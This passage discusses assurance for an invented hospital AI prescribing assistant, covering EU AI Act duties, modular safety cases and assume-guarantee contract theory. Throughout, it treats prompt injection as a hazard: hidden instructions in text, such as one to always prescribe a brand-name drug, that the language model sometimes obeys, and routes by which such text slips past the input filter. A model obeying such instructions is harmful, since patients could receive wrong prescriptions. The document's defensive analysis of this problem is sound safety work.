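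In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and a Californian transparency law. The framework covers the models OpenAI has deployed externally. It covers internal use only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight, so a reader who relied on it alone could miss much of what happens before release.

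Knowing that a model was trained on an isolated cluster also doesn't help a customer decide how to run it. A hospital that connects the model to patients' records creates an environment outside OpenAI's premises, and needs to know which kinds of text, tools and users the developer expected.

### What the EU AI Act requires suppliers to pass on

The EU AI Act (2024) requires companies to give their customers some of this information. Under Article 13, the provider of a high-risk AI system (the organisation that puts it on the market or into service under its own name) must give the deployer (the organisation that uses it) instructions for use. These must state the system's intended purpose, the accuracy found in testing, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could reduce the accuracy or put people at risk. Where appropriate, they must also specify the input data. Other required items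 include changes planned in advance, measures for human oversight, and maintenance.

If the prescribing assistant counted as high-risk, the hospital would be both its provider and its deployer, because it assembled the assistant and runs it under its own name. Article 13 would then require the hospital to write instructions for itself. A second hospital that adopted the finished assistant would benefit from those instructions. But the first hospital could not use Article 13 to get information from the maker of the dose calculator, which is an ordinary program.

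Article 25(4) is more useful to an integrator. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and anyone who supplies a tool, service, component or process for that system to specify, in a written agreement, the information, capabilities, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. This duty covers ordinary programs such as the dose calculator. The article does not list the necessary information, so a hospital that forgets to ask about assumptions may never learn of them. It also exempts suppliers who offer free and open-source components to the public, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model.

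Article 53 applies to developers of general-purpose models, whether or not the finished product is high-risk. They must give companies that intend to build on a model enough documentation to understand its capabilities and limitations. An annex sets the minimum contents, which include the model's intended tasks, the kinds of system it can be built into, its acceptable-use policy, how it interacts with outside software, and the format and maximum size of its inputs. Developers of open-source models are exempt unless their models pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

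The duties under Article 53 have applied since 2 August 2025, but developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the duties began to apply. The duties for high-risk systems, which include Articles 13 and 25(4), do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The later date is for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

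Under Article 25(4), the parties can write all seven fields of an assumption record into their agreement. The other two articles fill some of them by default.

| Field | Article 13, provider to deployer | Article 53, model developer to product builder |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | Partly: intended purpose, input specifications, circumstances that reduce accuracy | Partly: suitable kinds of system, format and maximum size of inputs |
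| Component and version | The whole system, with any changes planned in advance | The model, its release date and related software versions |
| Claim that fails | Partly: expected accuracy and known risks | Partly: a general account of capabilities and limitations |
| Who must make it true | Only for human oversight | Only where the acceptable-use policy binds the customer |
| Evidence that it is true | None about the deployer's premises | None about the product builder's premises |
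| Sign of a breach | Partly: how to collect and read the logs, where relevant | None |
| Review | Maintenance schedule and expected lifetime | None, though the developer must keep the documentation up to date |

The hospital would still have to turn such documents into assumptions. For example, a developer might report as a limitation that its model sometimes obeys instructions hidden in a text. The hospital would then have to infer the assumption that no text reaching the model contains such instructions, and find a component that can keep them out.

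Some problems arise between two suppliers' components and would appear in neither supplier's documents. The hospital's register listed nobody as responsible for ensuring that the dose calculator received the patient's weight in kilograms. The calculator's supplier could fulfil its written agreement by stating that the calculator expects kilograms, and the language model's developer could comply with Article 53 by stating that the model outputs text. Both statements would be accurate, but the model could still pass on a weight in pounds.

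## Joining the safety arguments of separate components

An integrator can look for gaps like the one between the language model and the dose calculator by comparing the components' safety arguments. This is easiest when each supplier delivers its argument as a module, a self-contained part of a safety case with a published list of what it establishes and what it relies on.

Kelly (2001), in *Concepts and Principles of Compositional Safety Case Construction*, worked out how to join separate safety arguments for integrated modular avionics, in which several of an aircraft's functions share one computing platform and engineers can add, remove or move applications. A safety case for one fixed configuration would need rewriting after every change, while one that covered every possible configuration would cost too much for all but the smallest systems. Kelly proposed dividing the safety case into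 modules that match the parts of the system, so that an engineer who replaced one application could replace one module of the argument and leave most of the others unchanged.

### What a module has to show

Kelly's interface for a module first lists the claims the module supports, the evidence it uses and the context it defines. It then lists the claims that still need support from another module, which the author may not be able to name yet, and any claims, evidence and context the author has taken from existing modules.

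In Goal Structuring Notation, a claim argued in another module appears as an "away goal", a box containing the claim and that module's name. Kelly gives the example of a system with several functions. For function B, the argument uses an away goal that refers to function B's own module. Nobody has argued yet that function C is safe, so a small diamond marks that claim as needing support. The argument covers the functions one at a time, which makes sense only if they are independent. Independence therefore becomes another away goal, which must be argued in a separate module.

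A supplier might prefer to publish its main claims and keep everything else private. Kelly lets the supplier leave out claims that are internal detail, but requires it to list all context and evidence, however deep in the argument they occur. He cites Ariane 5 as an example of what can happen when assumptions stay hidden.

A condition's place in the interface also matters. Kelly counts assumptions as context, and an integrator joining two modules only has to check that their contexts do not contradict each other. Suppose the calculator's supplier records "the weight is in kilograms" as context. The language model's module contains nothing about units, so the check finds no contradiction and succeeds. If the supplier instead lists the same sentence as a claim that needs support, the integrator has to find a module that supports it, and the claim stays visibly unsupported until someone does.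 Suppliers would therefore do better to list environmental assumptions among the claims that need support, even though the notation has a special oval for assumptions.

### Matching demands with guarantees

The following procedure combines Kelly's checks for a pair of modules with his advice on the safety case as a whole:

1. List each module's demands, meaning the claims that it relies on but does not support.
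2. Match each demand with a guarantee that another module supports. One demand may need several guarantees. If the author has named the supporting module, check that the claim is really there.
3. Check that the contexts and evidence of the matched modules agree.
4. Argue that the components do not interfere with one another.
5. Pass every unmatched demand to the safety case for the whole system as a remaining assumption.

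Kelly warns that the third step is harder to carry out than to state. In his simplest example, one module's argument holds at operating temperatures of 10 to 20°C and another's at 20 to 30°C, so together they cover only a system kept at exactly 20°C. Conflicts are harder to spot when suppliers describe the system differently. One supplier may have calculated a failure rate by assuming that two parts are independent, while another's diagram shows that one depends on the other.

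Authors can make matching easier by asking for no more than their argument needs. Kelly advises them to keep the context as wide as the argument allows, to state what they would accept rather than what they would like, and to demand a result without prescribing the method. For example, an application's author can demand that no other program overwrite the application's memory, and let the platform's maker decide how to prevent it.

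The fourth step covers both intended interactions, such as one application sending another a value, and unintended ones, such as one application overwriting another's memory. The platform's maker can often rule out the unintended ones for all applications at once, by pointing to hardware that keeps their memory separate. The intended ones depend on which applications are present, so the integrator has to examine them again for each configuration. Kelly suggests considering whether the sender sent the right value separately from whether it arrived intact, because the platform's maker can answer the second question in advance.

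The integrator records each successful match in what Kelly calls a safety case contract. Unlike a component's own contract, it describes an agreement between modules. It names the modules, shows which claim meets which demand, and lists the context and evidence that the integrator found consistent. If a supplier later rewrites its component, the integrator can check the new module against this record. The other modules can stay as they are if the new one still provides what the record lists.

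Kelly's avionics example has 14 modules. A change to one application affects only that application's module, provided its interface stays the same. Adding an application requires a new module and changes to two existing ones. In a smaller example, a change to how the platform manages memory could affect every module, because applications could then interfere with one another in new ways. Kelly worked out these effects from diagrams to illustrate the method, so they do not show how much work the method would save on a real aircraft.

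### Components designed for an unknown system

Many suppliers finish a component before they know which system it will go into. The automotive safety standard ISO 26262 calls such a component a safety element out of context. *Assurance Aware Contract-based Design for Safety-Critical Systems* (Sljivo, 2018) gives a real-time operating system and a computer vision system as examples. The supplier assumes a context, then develops the component and argues for its safety on that basis. The integrator checks whether the assumptions hold in the actual vehicle. If they do, the integrator can reuse the component and the supplier's safety evidence.

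One set of assumptions may not suit every vehicle, so Sljivo distinguishes strong contracts from weak ones. Every system that uses the component must satisfy the assumptions of its strong contracts, and then always gets their guarantees. A weak contract applies only in some systems. An integrator may use the component without meeting a weak contract's assumptions, but then cannot rely on that contract's guarantee.

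Sljivo, Gallina and colleagues, in *Tool-Supported Safety-Relevant Component Reuse*, tried this on the loading arm of a wheel loader. The component they studied moves the arm automatically to a set position. One safety requirement was that the arm stop within 0.04 radians, or about 2.3 degrees, of the correct position. The component's supplier could not know whether a given loader would be capable of high speed or whether its operator could change the set position. The researchers therefore wrote four weak contracts, each guaranteeing that the component would not send the arm a faulty positioning command. All four assumed that the signals from the operator's controls were correct. The further assumptions depended on the vehicle:

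| Vehicle | Fixed position | Adjustable position |
|---|---|---|
| Capable of high speed | The ground speed sensor works correctly. | The ground speed sensor works correctly and the position setting is correct. |
| Not capable of high speed | None | The position setting is correct. |

The loader in the case study had a top speed of 70 km/h and a fixed position, and the limit for moving the arm was 20 km/h. A program that required all four contracts to hold at once would have rejected every loader, because some contracts assumed the loader was capable of high speed and others assumed it was not. The study's software checked each contract separately and found that only the one for a fast loader with a fixed position applied. It then generated part of the loader's safety argument from that contract and the information attached to it.

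Sljivo's thesis tests the feasibility of the approach in two industrial case studies. The wheel loader study shows that software can select the applicable contract and assemble part of an argument from it. The research aims to reduce the cost of certification, which Sljivo puts at 25 to 75 per cent of development costs, but feasibility alone does not establish a saving. Sljivo and colleagues also noticed some improvement in communication among participants, although the case study was not designed to measure it. They caution that the software checks a model of the system, so engineers need separate evidence that the real component behaves as its contract states.

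The approach also relies on the supplier to foresee which differences between systems will matter. Two yes-or-no differences gave four contracts for the loading arm, and ten would give 1,024. The supplier of a general-purpose language model would struggle even to list the differences.

### A component that detects workers

A component built with machine learning can also have a module. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) gives an example from ExamAI, a German project on testing and auditing AI. A component in an automated workplace reports whether a worker is in a certain area, and its supplier guarantees that this information is always correct if certain assumptions hold.

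Some of the assumptions rule out particular faults in the data the component receives. For each of these, the manufacturer of the whole system looks for a matching guarantee in the module for the component that provides the data. If there is one, it discharges the assumption.

Other assumptions remain because they have no match anywhere in the system. With an infrared camera, for example, the component can detect workers only if their body heat shows through their clothes. The manufacturer might therefore have to restrict what workers may wear, and the company running the workplace would have to enforce the rule. This assumption would be easy to miss because few people would expect a safety argument about software to cover clothing.

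The guarantee is too strong for most real products. Adler and Klaes put the error rate of machine-learned models on common classification tasks between one in ten and one in a thousand, even after developers have taken many of the usual precautions. A supplier could seldom promise that information from such a component is always correct and would have to offer a probability instead.

Adler and Klaes presented their proposal at a workshop with people from industry, accident insurers and standards bodies. One difficulty was that auditors had no objective criteria for accepting a safety argument, so two auditors might reach different verdicts on the same argument. Few people have the necessary background in both safety and data science, and a checklist can be quicker and cheaper than a safety argument.

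Companies were also concerned about trade secrets. A supplier could publish a module's interface and hide the argument inside, but outsiders may know of counter-arguments that the supplier has missed, and they cannot raise them without seeing the argument. The hospital's team has this problem with most of its suppliers. It can check whether one component's guarantee matches another's assumption, but it has to trust that the supplier's guarantee is true.

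### A match and a gap in the prescribing assistant

In the invented hospital, the team begins with entry M1 in its register, the language model's assumption that the text it receives contains no hidden instructions. The input filter's guarantee uses almost the same words. When the team compares the contexts, however, it finds that the suppliers define "hidden instructions" differently. The filter's supplier means sentences addressed to an AI system. The model's supplier also includes sentences that seem to be addressed to the doctor, such as "always prescribe the brand-name version", because the model sometimes obeys them. The filter's supplier tests its product against the wider definition and confirms that the guarantee still holds. The team can then record the match:

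| Part of the safety case contract | What the team records |
|---|---|
| Modules | Input filter 2.3 and language model, March 2026 release |
| Demand | M1: The text contains no hidden instructions. |
| Guarantee that meets it | No text reaching the model contains hidden instructions. |
| Agreed context | The model supplier's wider definition of hidden instructions |
| Evidence | The filter supplier's new test report |
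| Assumptions behind the guarantee | F1: All text reaching the model passes through the filter. F2: The text is in English. |

In the last row, the match has replaced one assumption with two others, F1 and F2. The team can discharge F1 by combining the platform's guarantee that every message arrives by its set route with evidence that the settings route all text through the filter. The platform's guarantee in turn assumes trustworthy administrators. No component guarantees F2, so it becomes a remaining assumption, and the medical records office has not yet provided evidence for it. The model's protection against hidden instructions therefore depends partly on the language of the letters other hospitals send.

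No guarantee matches entry C2, the calculator's requirement that the weight be in kilograms. The platform guarantees only that the figure arrives unaltered, so a weight sent in pounds reaches the calculator in pounds.

The team could support C2 with evidence that the hospital's scales and forms use kilograms, but the model might take a weight from another hospital's letter. A better solution would be a small program that reads the weight and its unit from a fixed place in the patient's record, converts the weight if necessary and sends it directly to the calculator. That program would need its own assumption that staff had entered the right unit. Until the team has built and tested the program, C2 remains an unsupported assumption in the safety case for the whole assistant.

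The team must also argue that the components do not interfere with one another. The platform's guarantee covers the route and content of each message but not how long it takes to arrive. If the retriever sends the filter several hundred pages, that could delay a dose calculation until the doctor has moved on to another patient. The model might then put the first patient's dose into the second patient's recommendation. None of the suppliers' entries in the register covers timing.

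### Hazards that no module covers

A common objection to modular safety cases is that safety belongs to the whole system, so people who argue about it one component at a time can miss hazards that arise between components. Kelly's report includes an example from C. H. Pygott's template argument for avionics. When a system starts up, a fast process may report a slower one as failed because the slower one has not begun to communicate, even though both could be working as designed. If this keeps happening, the system may use up much of its spare capacity before anything has failed.

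The matching procedure would entirely miss a similar hazard in the hospital. Suppose a doctor asks about a painkiller for a patient with weak kidneys. The retriever returns an exact copy of the approved passage on the painkiller but misses a warning in the kidney guideline. The model's draft agrees with the passage, and the calculator works out the dose correctly from the figures it receives. Every component has met its guarantee, yet the recommendation could harm the patient. No supplier promised or demanded that the retriever find every relevant passage, so the team has no unmatched demand to find.

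Kelly accepts that joining the arguments for individual parts will not produce a complete safety case, but he calls it a misconception that a modular approach must therefore ignore the whole. He covers interactions between parts in separate modules. This helps the hospital only if someone thinks of the interaction and writes a module about it.

The team is more likely to think of it if they start from the possible harms. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) take this kind of whole-system approach in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*. BIG stands for "balanced, integrated and grounded", and they intend the argument for AI systems of varying capability, autonomy and criticality. The hospital's team could apply such an approach by asking how a recommendation might injure a patient, given how the doctor reads and uses it. An obvious answer is that the recommendation might be incomplete. The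 team could then require the retriever to find every relevant warning, and the matching procedure would show that no supplier guarantees this.

The whole-system approach therefore makes the modular one more useful, because it adds demands that the suppliers did not think of. It still depends on people imagining the right interactions. The assistant's five components form 26 combinations of two or more, including ten pairs, not counting the doctor. Even a team that examines every combination can miss a hazard within one.

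It is also harder to keep components apart when they communicate in ordinary language. Kelly notes that engineers can argue about parts separately only to the extent that the system keeps them independent. Avionics engineers can use hardware to stop one program from writing to another's memory, but the hospital cannot stop the retriever's text from influencing the model, because the text is meant to influence it. Kelly cites a European railway standard that covers unintended effects through intended connections, such as a failed unit flooding a shared data line with messages. Similarly, a hidden instruction would reach the prescribing assistant's model through a connection that the assistant needs.

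Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2025), in *What's Your Context*, start from the BIG argument and still see significant challenges for engineers who want to use general-purpose AI in safety-critical systems. They warn that the way developers make such components can be too complex for established methods, which assume a specific context. Unlike an avionics engineer, who can list the messages that one application may send another, the hospital's team can't list every text that might reach its model or predict the model's response to each. The team therefore can't be sure that the module's interface includes everything the other components depend on.

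## Combining contracts by formula

The hospital's team read the language model's assumption M1 and the filter's guarantee, and judged that the guarantee supported the assumption. If suppliers state their contracts exactly enough, a formula can make this check and also give the contract of the combined system. Engineers developed this algebra of contracts mainly for cars, aircraft and other machines built from many suppliers' parts. *Contracts for System Design* (Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues, 2018) unified the algebra's many versions in one general theory. In that theory, a contract consists of two collections: the environments in which a component has to work, and the components that count as correct.

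### Contracts as sets of behaviours

A behaviour is one complete history of the system, such as everything that happens between a doctor's question and the finished recommendation. A property is the set of behaviours that meet some criterion. For example, "All text passes the filter" is the set of behaviours in which no text bypasses the filter. *Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Incer, Benveniste and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli, 2023) also treats a component as a set, made up of every behaviour it can display. A component satisfies a property if all its behaviours belong to that property. Connecting two components leaves only the behaviours that both allow.

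A contract is a pair of properties (A, G), where A is the assumption and G is the guarantee. An environment is legal if all its behaviours lie within A. A component implements the contract if all its behaviours in every legal environment lie within G. The contract does not restrict the component's behaviour in any other environment.

Two suppliers can write the same contract differently. Both might assume that all text passes the filter, while one guarantees "the text is clean" and the other guarantees "if all text passes the filter, the text is clean". Exactly the same components implement both versions, because neither restricts a component when the assumption is false. To get a single version, engineers widen the guarantee G to include every behaviour outside the assumption A. The result, "G or not A", is called the saturated form and means the same as the if-then wording.

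When both contracts are in saturated form, a team can easily tell whether a new component can replace an old one. A contract refines another if its assumption is at least as wide and its guarantee at least as narrow. If a new version of the hospital's filter handled Polish as well as English and kept its old guarantee, its contract would refine the old one, and the team could install the new version without combining all the contracts again. A new language model that wrote better drafts but accepted only short texts would not qualify, because the old contract covered long texts as well.

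### The formula for two connected components

Suppose component 1 has the contract (A1, G1) and component 2 has (A2, G2), both in saturated form. If each component implements its contract, the connected pair satisfies both guarantees, so the combined guarantee is "G1 and G2".

The combined assumption takes more work. The outside world, together with component 1, must form a legal environment for component 2, and the same must be true the other way round. Incer and colleagues credit this principle to the computer scientists Martín Abadi and Leslie Lamport. Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues (2015), in *Contract Theories*, express it as two conditions on the combined assumption A:

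- Every behaviour in both A and G2 is also in A1.
- Every behaviour in both A and G1 is also in A2.

They take the largest A that meets both conditions, since a larger A lets the system work in more environments. It can be found in four steps:

1. Under the condition on A1, a behaviour may belong to A if it is in A1 or outside G2. So A lies within "A1 or not G2".
2. Under the condition on A2, A also lies within "A2 or not G1".
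3. The largest possible A is therefore "(A1 or not G2) and (A2 or not G1)".
4. Multiplying this out gives four groups of behaviours: "A1 and A2", "A1 and not G1", "A2 and not G2", and "not G1 and not G2". Because G1 is saturated, it contains everything outside A1. Any behaviour outside G1 must then be inside A1, so "A1 and not G1" is simply "not G1". In the same way, "A2 and not G2" is "not G2", and the last group adds nothing new.

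The combined contract is:

- Guarantee: G1 and G2
- Assumption: (A1 and A2) or not (G1 and G2)

The condition on A1 explains how a guarantee can remove an assumption. The outside world has to make A1 true only in behaviours where component 2 keeps its guarantee G2. If G2 alone makes A1 true, A1 places no requirement on the outside world. If G2 makes A1 true only under some further condition, the outside world has to meet that condition instead of A1 itself.

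The clause "or not (G1 and G2)" adds every behaviour in which at least one component breaks its contract. Correct components never behave this way, but including these behaviours in the formula can mislead people.

### The filter and the model in the prescribing assistant

For the invented hospital, three letters are enough:

- s: All text passes the filter.
- c: The text reaching the model is clean, meaning that it contains no hidden instructions.
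- o: The order is sound, meaning that the prescription in the model's draft agrees with the passages supplied.

The filter assumes s and guarantees c, so its saturated guarantee is "if s then c". The model assumes c and guarantees o, so its saturated guarantee is "if c then o". The filter also assumes English text, which the example omits for clarity. The table shows what the formula gives for each combination of truth values for s, c and o.

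| s | c | o | Filter keeps its guarantee | Model keeps its guarantee | In the combined assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | True | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| True | True | False | Yes | No | Yes |
| True | False | True | No | Yes | Yes |
| True | False | False | No | Yes | Yes |
| False | True | True | Yes | Yes | No |
| False | True | False | Yes | No | Yes |
| False | False | True | Yes | Yes | No |
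| False | False | False | Yes | Yes | No |

If both components meet their guarantees, only four rows are possible. Of these, the combined assumption includes only the one where s is true, so for working components it reduces to s. The filter's guarantee has discharged c, and the combined contract guarantees clean text and a sound order as long as all text passes through the filter. The team still has to discharge s, which is entry F1 in its register.

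In one of the excluded rows, the text is clean and the order is sound even though some text bypassed the filter. This outcome was luck, because the filter's guarantee doesn't cover text that bypasses it.

The formula gives a wrong answer if the guarantees are unsaturated. With plain c and o, the combined assumption becomes "(s and c) or not (c and o)". The bottom row, in which text bypasses the filter and the order is unsound, then counts as legal. The combined contract would therefore guarantee clean text and sound orders even in a hospital where text bypasses the filter.

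*A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts*, by Kastenbaum, Boyer and Talpin, presents a version of contract theory whose proofs a computer has checked. Errors are therefore more likely to come from the contracts people put into the formula than from the formula itself.

### Two contracts for one component

A supplier may also write several contracts for a single component, perhaps because different teams dealt with its accuracy and its speed. The invented language model might come with these two:

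- If the text is clean, the order is sound.
- If the text has at most 2,000 words, the model answers within ten seconds.

Conjunction combines the two contracts so that each guarantee holds whenever its own assumption does. The combined contract has the assumption "A1 or A2" and the guarantee "G1 and G2". Given a clean text of 5,000 words, the model must still produce a sound order but may take longer than ten seconds. Neither contract's guarantee discharges the other's assumption, because both assumptions concern the world outside the same component.

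Incer and colleagues also define a stricter operation, merging, whose assumption is "A1 and A2". The merged contract would require nothing of the model for the 5,000-word text. Merging the four contracts that Sljivo and colleagues wrote for the wheel loader's arm would produce an assumption that no vehicle satisfies, whereas conjunction still applies each contract to the vehicles that meet its assumption.

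But conjunction can be too permissive. In the 2015 slides, Benveniste and colleagues call it inadequate in practice for contracts with no variables in common, because their method then accepts every environment as legal.

### Assumptions that contradict each other

Suppose the hospital's filter can read only plain text, so its supplier assumes that the platform strips formatting from documents. The model reads doses from tables, so its supplier assumes that the platform keeps the formatting. No platform can satisfy both assumptions, so "A1 and A2" is empty.

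The formula still returns an assumption, because "not (G1 and G2)" remains. This assumption contains every behaviour in which the filter or the model breaks its contract. Benveniste and colleagues call two contracts compatible if their combination has at least one legal environment, so these two are compatible. But the legal environments are useless, because no behaviour is possible in any of them if both components work correctly.

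A more useful test is whether A1, A2, G1 and G2 can all be true together. This is equivalent to testing whether the combined assumption and the combined guarantee overlap, because requiring "G1 and G2" removes the behaviours in which a component fails and leaves only "A1 and A2 and G1 and G2". The filter and the model pass the test because all four hold when s, c and o are true, but they fail it once the contradictory assumptions about formatting are added. For all five of the assistant's components, the team would have to test five assumptions and five guarantees together.

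Passing the test shows only that at least one suitable behaviour exists. Kelly's two modules would pass even though their temperature ranges meet at a single point. Someone still has to check that the hospital can work in the conditions that remain. The test also needs exact statements, but suppliers mostly write prose, in which conflicts are harder to find.

### Components that rely on each other

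In the examples so far, the model relied on the filter but the filter did not rely on the model. Now suppose doctors can ask follow-up questions, and with each one the platform sends the model's earlier drafts back through the filter. The filter's supplier tested it with a careful model, whose drafts never contained hidden instructions. The model's supplier tested the model behind that filter. Their contracts are:

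- Filter: If the drafts are clean, the text reaching the model is clean.
- Model: If the text reaching the model is clean, the drafts are clean.

Each component's guarantee matches the other's assumption, but this doesn't prove either guarantee. "If G1 then G2" and "if G2 then G1" are both true even when G1 and G2 are false. For example, a hidden instruction in one draft could pass through the filter, and the model could copy it into the next draft, and this could continue indefinitely without either component breaking its contract. Someone matching demands by hand could miss this problem, record two successes and think the proof was complete.

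The joint test does not reveal the problem, because the drafts and the text could all be clean. But the formula gives the assumption "the text is clean or the drafts are clean", which shows that something is still missing. The team cannot look for it in the outside world, since both halves of the assumption depend on the filter and the model.

Benveniste and colleagues name circular reasoning as the main issue in early work on formal contracts. The usual repair is to include time in the contracts. If each question and its draft make up one round, the contracts become:

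- Filter: If all drafts from before round n are clean, the text reaching the model in round n is clean.
- Model: If all text up to and including round n is clean, the draft in round n is clean.

In round 1 there are no earlier drafts, so the filter's condition is automatically true and the text is clean. The model must then write a clean draft, which satisfies the filter's condition for round 2, and so on for every later round. This proof by induction works because each component relies only on what the other has already done. If anything goes wrong, the filter or the model must have broken its contract in the first round where something did.

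Jayadev Misra and K. Mani Chandy published an argument of this kind for communicating processes in 1981. Cliff Jones developed a related method for programs that share variables. Abadi and Lamport later worked out general conditions under which such reasoning is valid.

The argument works for safety properties, which require that something bad never happens. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) defines a safety property as one where every violating history has an initial part after which no continuation can satisfy the property. Every violation therefore has a first moment, and the induction relies on this.

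A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, and a component that is still waiting has not yet violated it. Suppose the filter promises to eventually release the text if the model eventually reports that it is ready, and the model promises to eventually report that it is ready if the text eventually arrives. Both could wait forever, and there would be no first round in which either one failed. To prevent this, one of them has to act without waiting for the other. For example, the filter could promise to release every text within two seconds of receiving it, whether or not the model has reported that it is ready. A deadline does not help if each still waits for the other. *A Contract Framework for Reasoning about Safety and Progress* (Ben-Hafaiedh, Graf and Quinton, 2010) gives a condition under which circular reasoning can show that one contract refines another. Its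 case study is a network protocol that must ensure both safety and progress.

Even for safety, the suppliers' test reports do not show that the filter stops every hidden instruction in every round, which the induction requires. A filter that stops 99 per cent of them will eventually let one through. If the model copies that instruction into a draft, the filter's assumption no longer holds, and its contract guarantees nothing about later rounds. Neither supplier tested that situation, because the filter's supplier used a model whose drafts were always clean and the model's supplier used text that the filter had already screened.

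The filter's supplier could instead test it on drafts from a careless model, or on drafts with hidden instructions planted in them. If the filter catches those too, the supplier can drop the assumption about drafts from its contract, which removes the circularity.

### Pacti, a tool for combining contracts

Pacti is an open-source program for combining contracts. It represents each contract as lists of inputs and outputs, assumptions about the inputs, and guarantees about how the outputs relate to the inputs. Incer, Badithela and colleagues (2023), in *Pacti*, explain that the plain formula gives results too long for people to read or for programs to process repeatedly. Pacti therefore drops the behaviours in which a component fails and keeps only the part based on "A1 and A2". This avoids the trap of contradictory assumptions, because they combine into an assumption that no environment can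 meet. Pacti also rewrites the combined contract to mention only the inputs and outputs of the whole system.

Their simplest example connects two buffers in series. The first accepts an input of at most 2 and guarantees that its output is no larger than its input. The second makes the same guarantee but accepts at most 1. Pacti computes that the pair accepts an input of at most 1 and that the final output is no larger than this input. The second buffer's limit therefore replaces the first buffer's looser limit on the system's input.

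The hospital could do the same kind of calculation for text length. If the retriever returns passages of at most 500 words each and the model accepts at most 10,000 words, the combined assumption is that the retriever returns no more than 20 passages. The team can enforce that with a setting.

Pacti can also work backwards. Given the contract wanted for the whole system and the contract of one part, an operation called the quotient finds the contract of the missing part. Incer and colleagues used it for a self-driving car approaching a crosswalk. They wanted the probability that the car behaved safely towards a pedestrian to be at least 0.99 × (1 − 0.1d), where d is the distance to the crosswalk, from 1 to 10. The controller's contract gave a probability of at least 1.58 × T − 0.622, where T is the share of pedestrians that the object detector recognises. It applied only if T was at least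 0.6. Pacti computed that T must be at least 1.02 − 0.063d and never below 0.6:

| Distance d | Probability of safe behaviour required | Share of pedestrians the detector must recognise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.60 |

An engineer can check a detector against the right-hand column without the rest of the car. But these figures come from a mathematical model, not road trials. The car's contract, which requires no safety at distance 10, is also far too weak for real use.

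In another case study, the researchers planned paths for five robots on a grid. Some contracts let each robot move by at most one cell per step, and others kept any two robots from sharing a cell. At each step, Pacti merged these contracts, and each robot's next move came from the safe moves that remained. The researchers ran the paths on the Robotarium, a robotics testbed, without conflicts between robots. This is closer to a practical trial than the crosswalk example, but the robots' possible moves were few and completely known.

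Pacti does not combine two components if each one's assumptions depend on the other's outputs, so it would reject the filter and the model in the version with follow-up questions. According to *Early Design Exploration of Aerospace Systems Using Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2024), the only statements it supported were linear inequalities, such as "the output is at most twice the input plus one", though it was designed so that other kinds could be added.

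### What a language model rarely offers

The algebra requires statements that are definitely true or false of every behaviour. "The text has at most 10,000 words" nearly meets this requirement once the suppliers agree on how to count. "The text is clean" is harder to settle, because even with a shared definition of a hidden instruction, people could disagree about whether a particular sentence is one. That doubt is easy to forget when the statement is written as c.

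A contract also allows no exceptions, so "if c then o" cannot mean that clean texts usually lead to sound orders. The maker of a dose calculator can sometimes prove from the code that the program keeps its guarantee, but the supplier of a language model generally has only test results. Benveniste and colleagues point out that tests can show that a component breaks its contract but not that it implements it. A thousand sound orders from clean texts therefore do not establish "if c then o".

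A language model may also give different answers to the same question. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) note in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required for Safe LLM Agent* that existing contract methods for machines assume well-understood random noise, which is unlike how a language model picks its words. They propose contracts that hold with a stated probability.

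Pacti's assumptions are also hard to write for a language model, because they can mention only the inputs listed for a component. A buffer's only input is a number, but a language model takes text, and its behaviour may change with features of the text that nobody thought to list, such as the tone of a letter or the order of two passages.

Xiao and colleagues avoid some of these difficulties by writing contracts about an agent's tool calls. Their system, ContrAgent, has a fixed set of tests that an ordinary program can run, such as whether the agent has called a certain tool, how often, and whether a value in the call matches a recorded value. A contract for a shop's agent can require approval before any refund and limit the refund amount. On four benchmarks, ContrAgent performed competitively with other safeguards, including language models acting as judges, and took far less time per call.

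The hospital could use such a contract to require that the weight sent to the calculator match the weight in the patient's record, but not to check that an order is sound, because no simple test of a tool call can establish that. ContrAgent checks each contract on its own and looks for conflicts within a collection, which Xiao and colleagues describe as a first step towards composition. It does not yet combine the contracts of several agents.

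Writing contracts in this form can help even if nobody applies the formula. Benveniste and colleagues report that the industrial partners in Speeds, a European research project, said contracts had substantially improved their requirements, although this was the partners' own evaluation. Anyone who writes "if c then o" for the hospital's model has to decide what c means, and would probably then find that the two suppliers disagreed about hidden instructions.

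## Finding conflicts among recorded assumptions

The invented hospital's register is still written in prose, so the team cannot yet apply the joint test for contracts to it. Its entries can conflict in at least five ways, most of which do not look like contradictions when read.

### Kinds of conflict

Two entries contradict each other if no environment can satisfy both, as with the filter that needed text without formatting and the model that needed tables. Three or more entries can also contradict each other even if any two of them are compatible, and comparing the register's entries in pairs will miss this kind of contradiction.

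Suppliers can also use the same word or number for different things. Suppose the hospital's record software exports weights in pounds and the dose calculator reads them as kilograms, but the recorded assumptions omit the units. If both entries list weights "up to 150", they seem to agree, but the calculator will treat a 68-kilogram patient as weighing 150 kilograms and more than double any dose based on weight. If the software's limit were 330 instead, the entries would seem to disagree, although 330 pounds is almost exactly 150 kilograms.

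Sometimes every entry can hold at once, but only in conditions too narrow for the intended use. The hospital's filter needs English text, and its language model needs adult patients. The two work together for adults whose documents are all in English. A hospital that receives letters in Spanish and has a children's ward needs more than that, and comparing the suppliers' entries only with one another won't reveal the shortfall.

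A route that bypasses a component is harder to see in a list of assumptions. Entry F1 assumes that all text reaching the model passes through the filter. Suppose the dose calculator returns each dose with a comment copied from the patient's record, and the platform sends both straight to the model. The comment bypasses the filter, which makes F1 false even though no other entry contradicts it. The team can look for such routes by drawing the components as points and the connections as arrows, then deleting the filter. If a path of arrows still leads from any source of outside text to the model, F1 is false.

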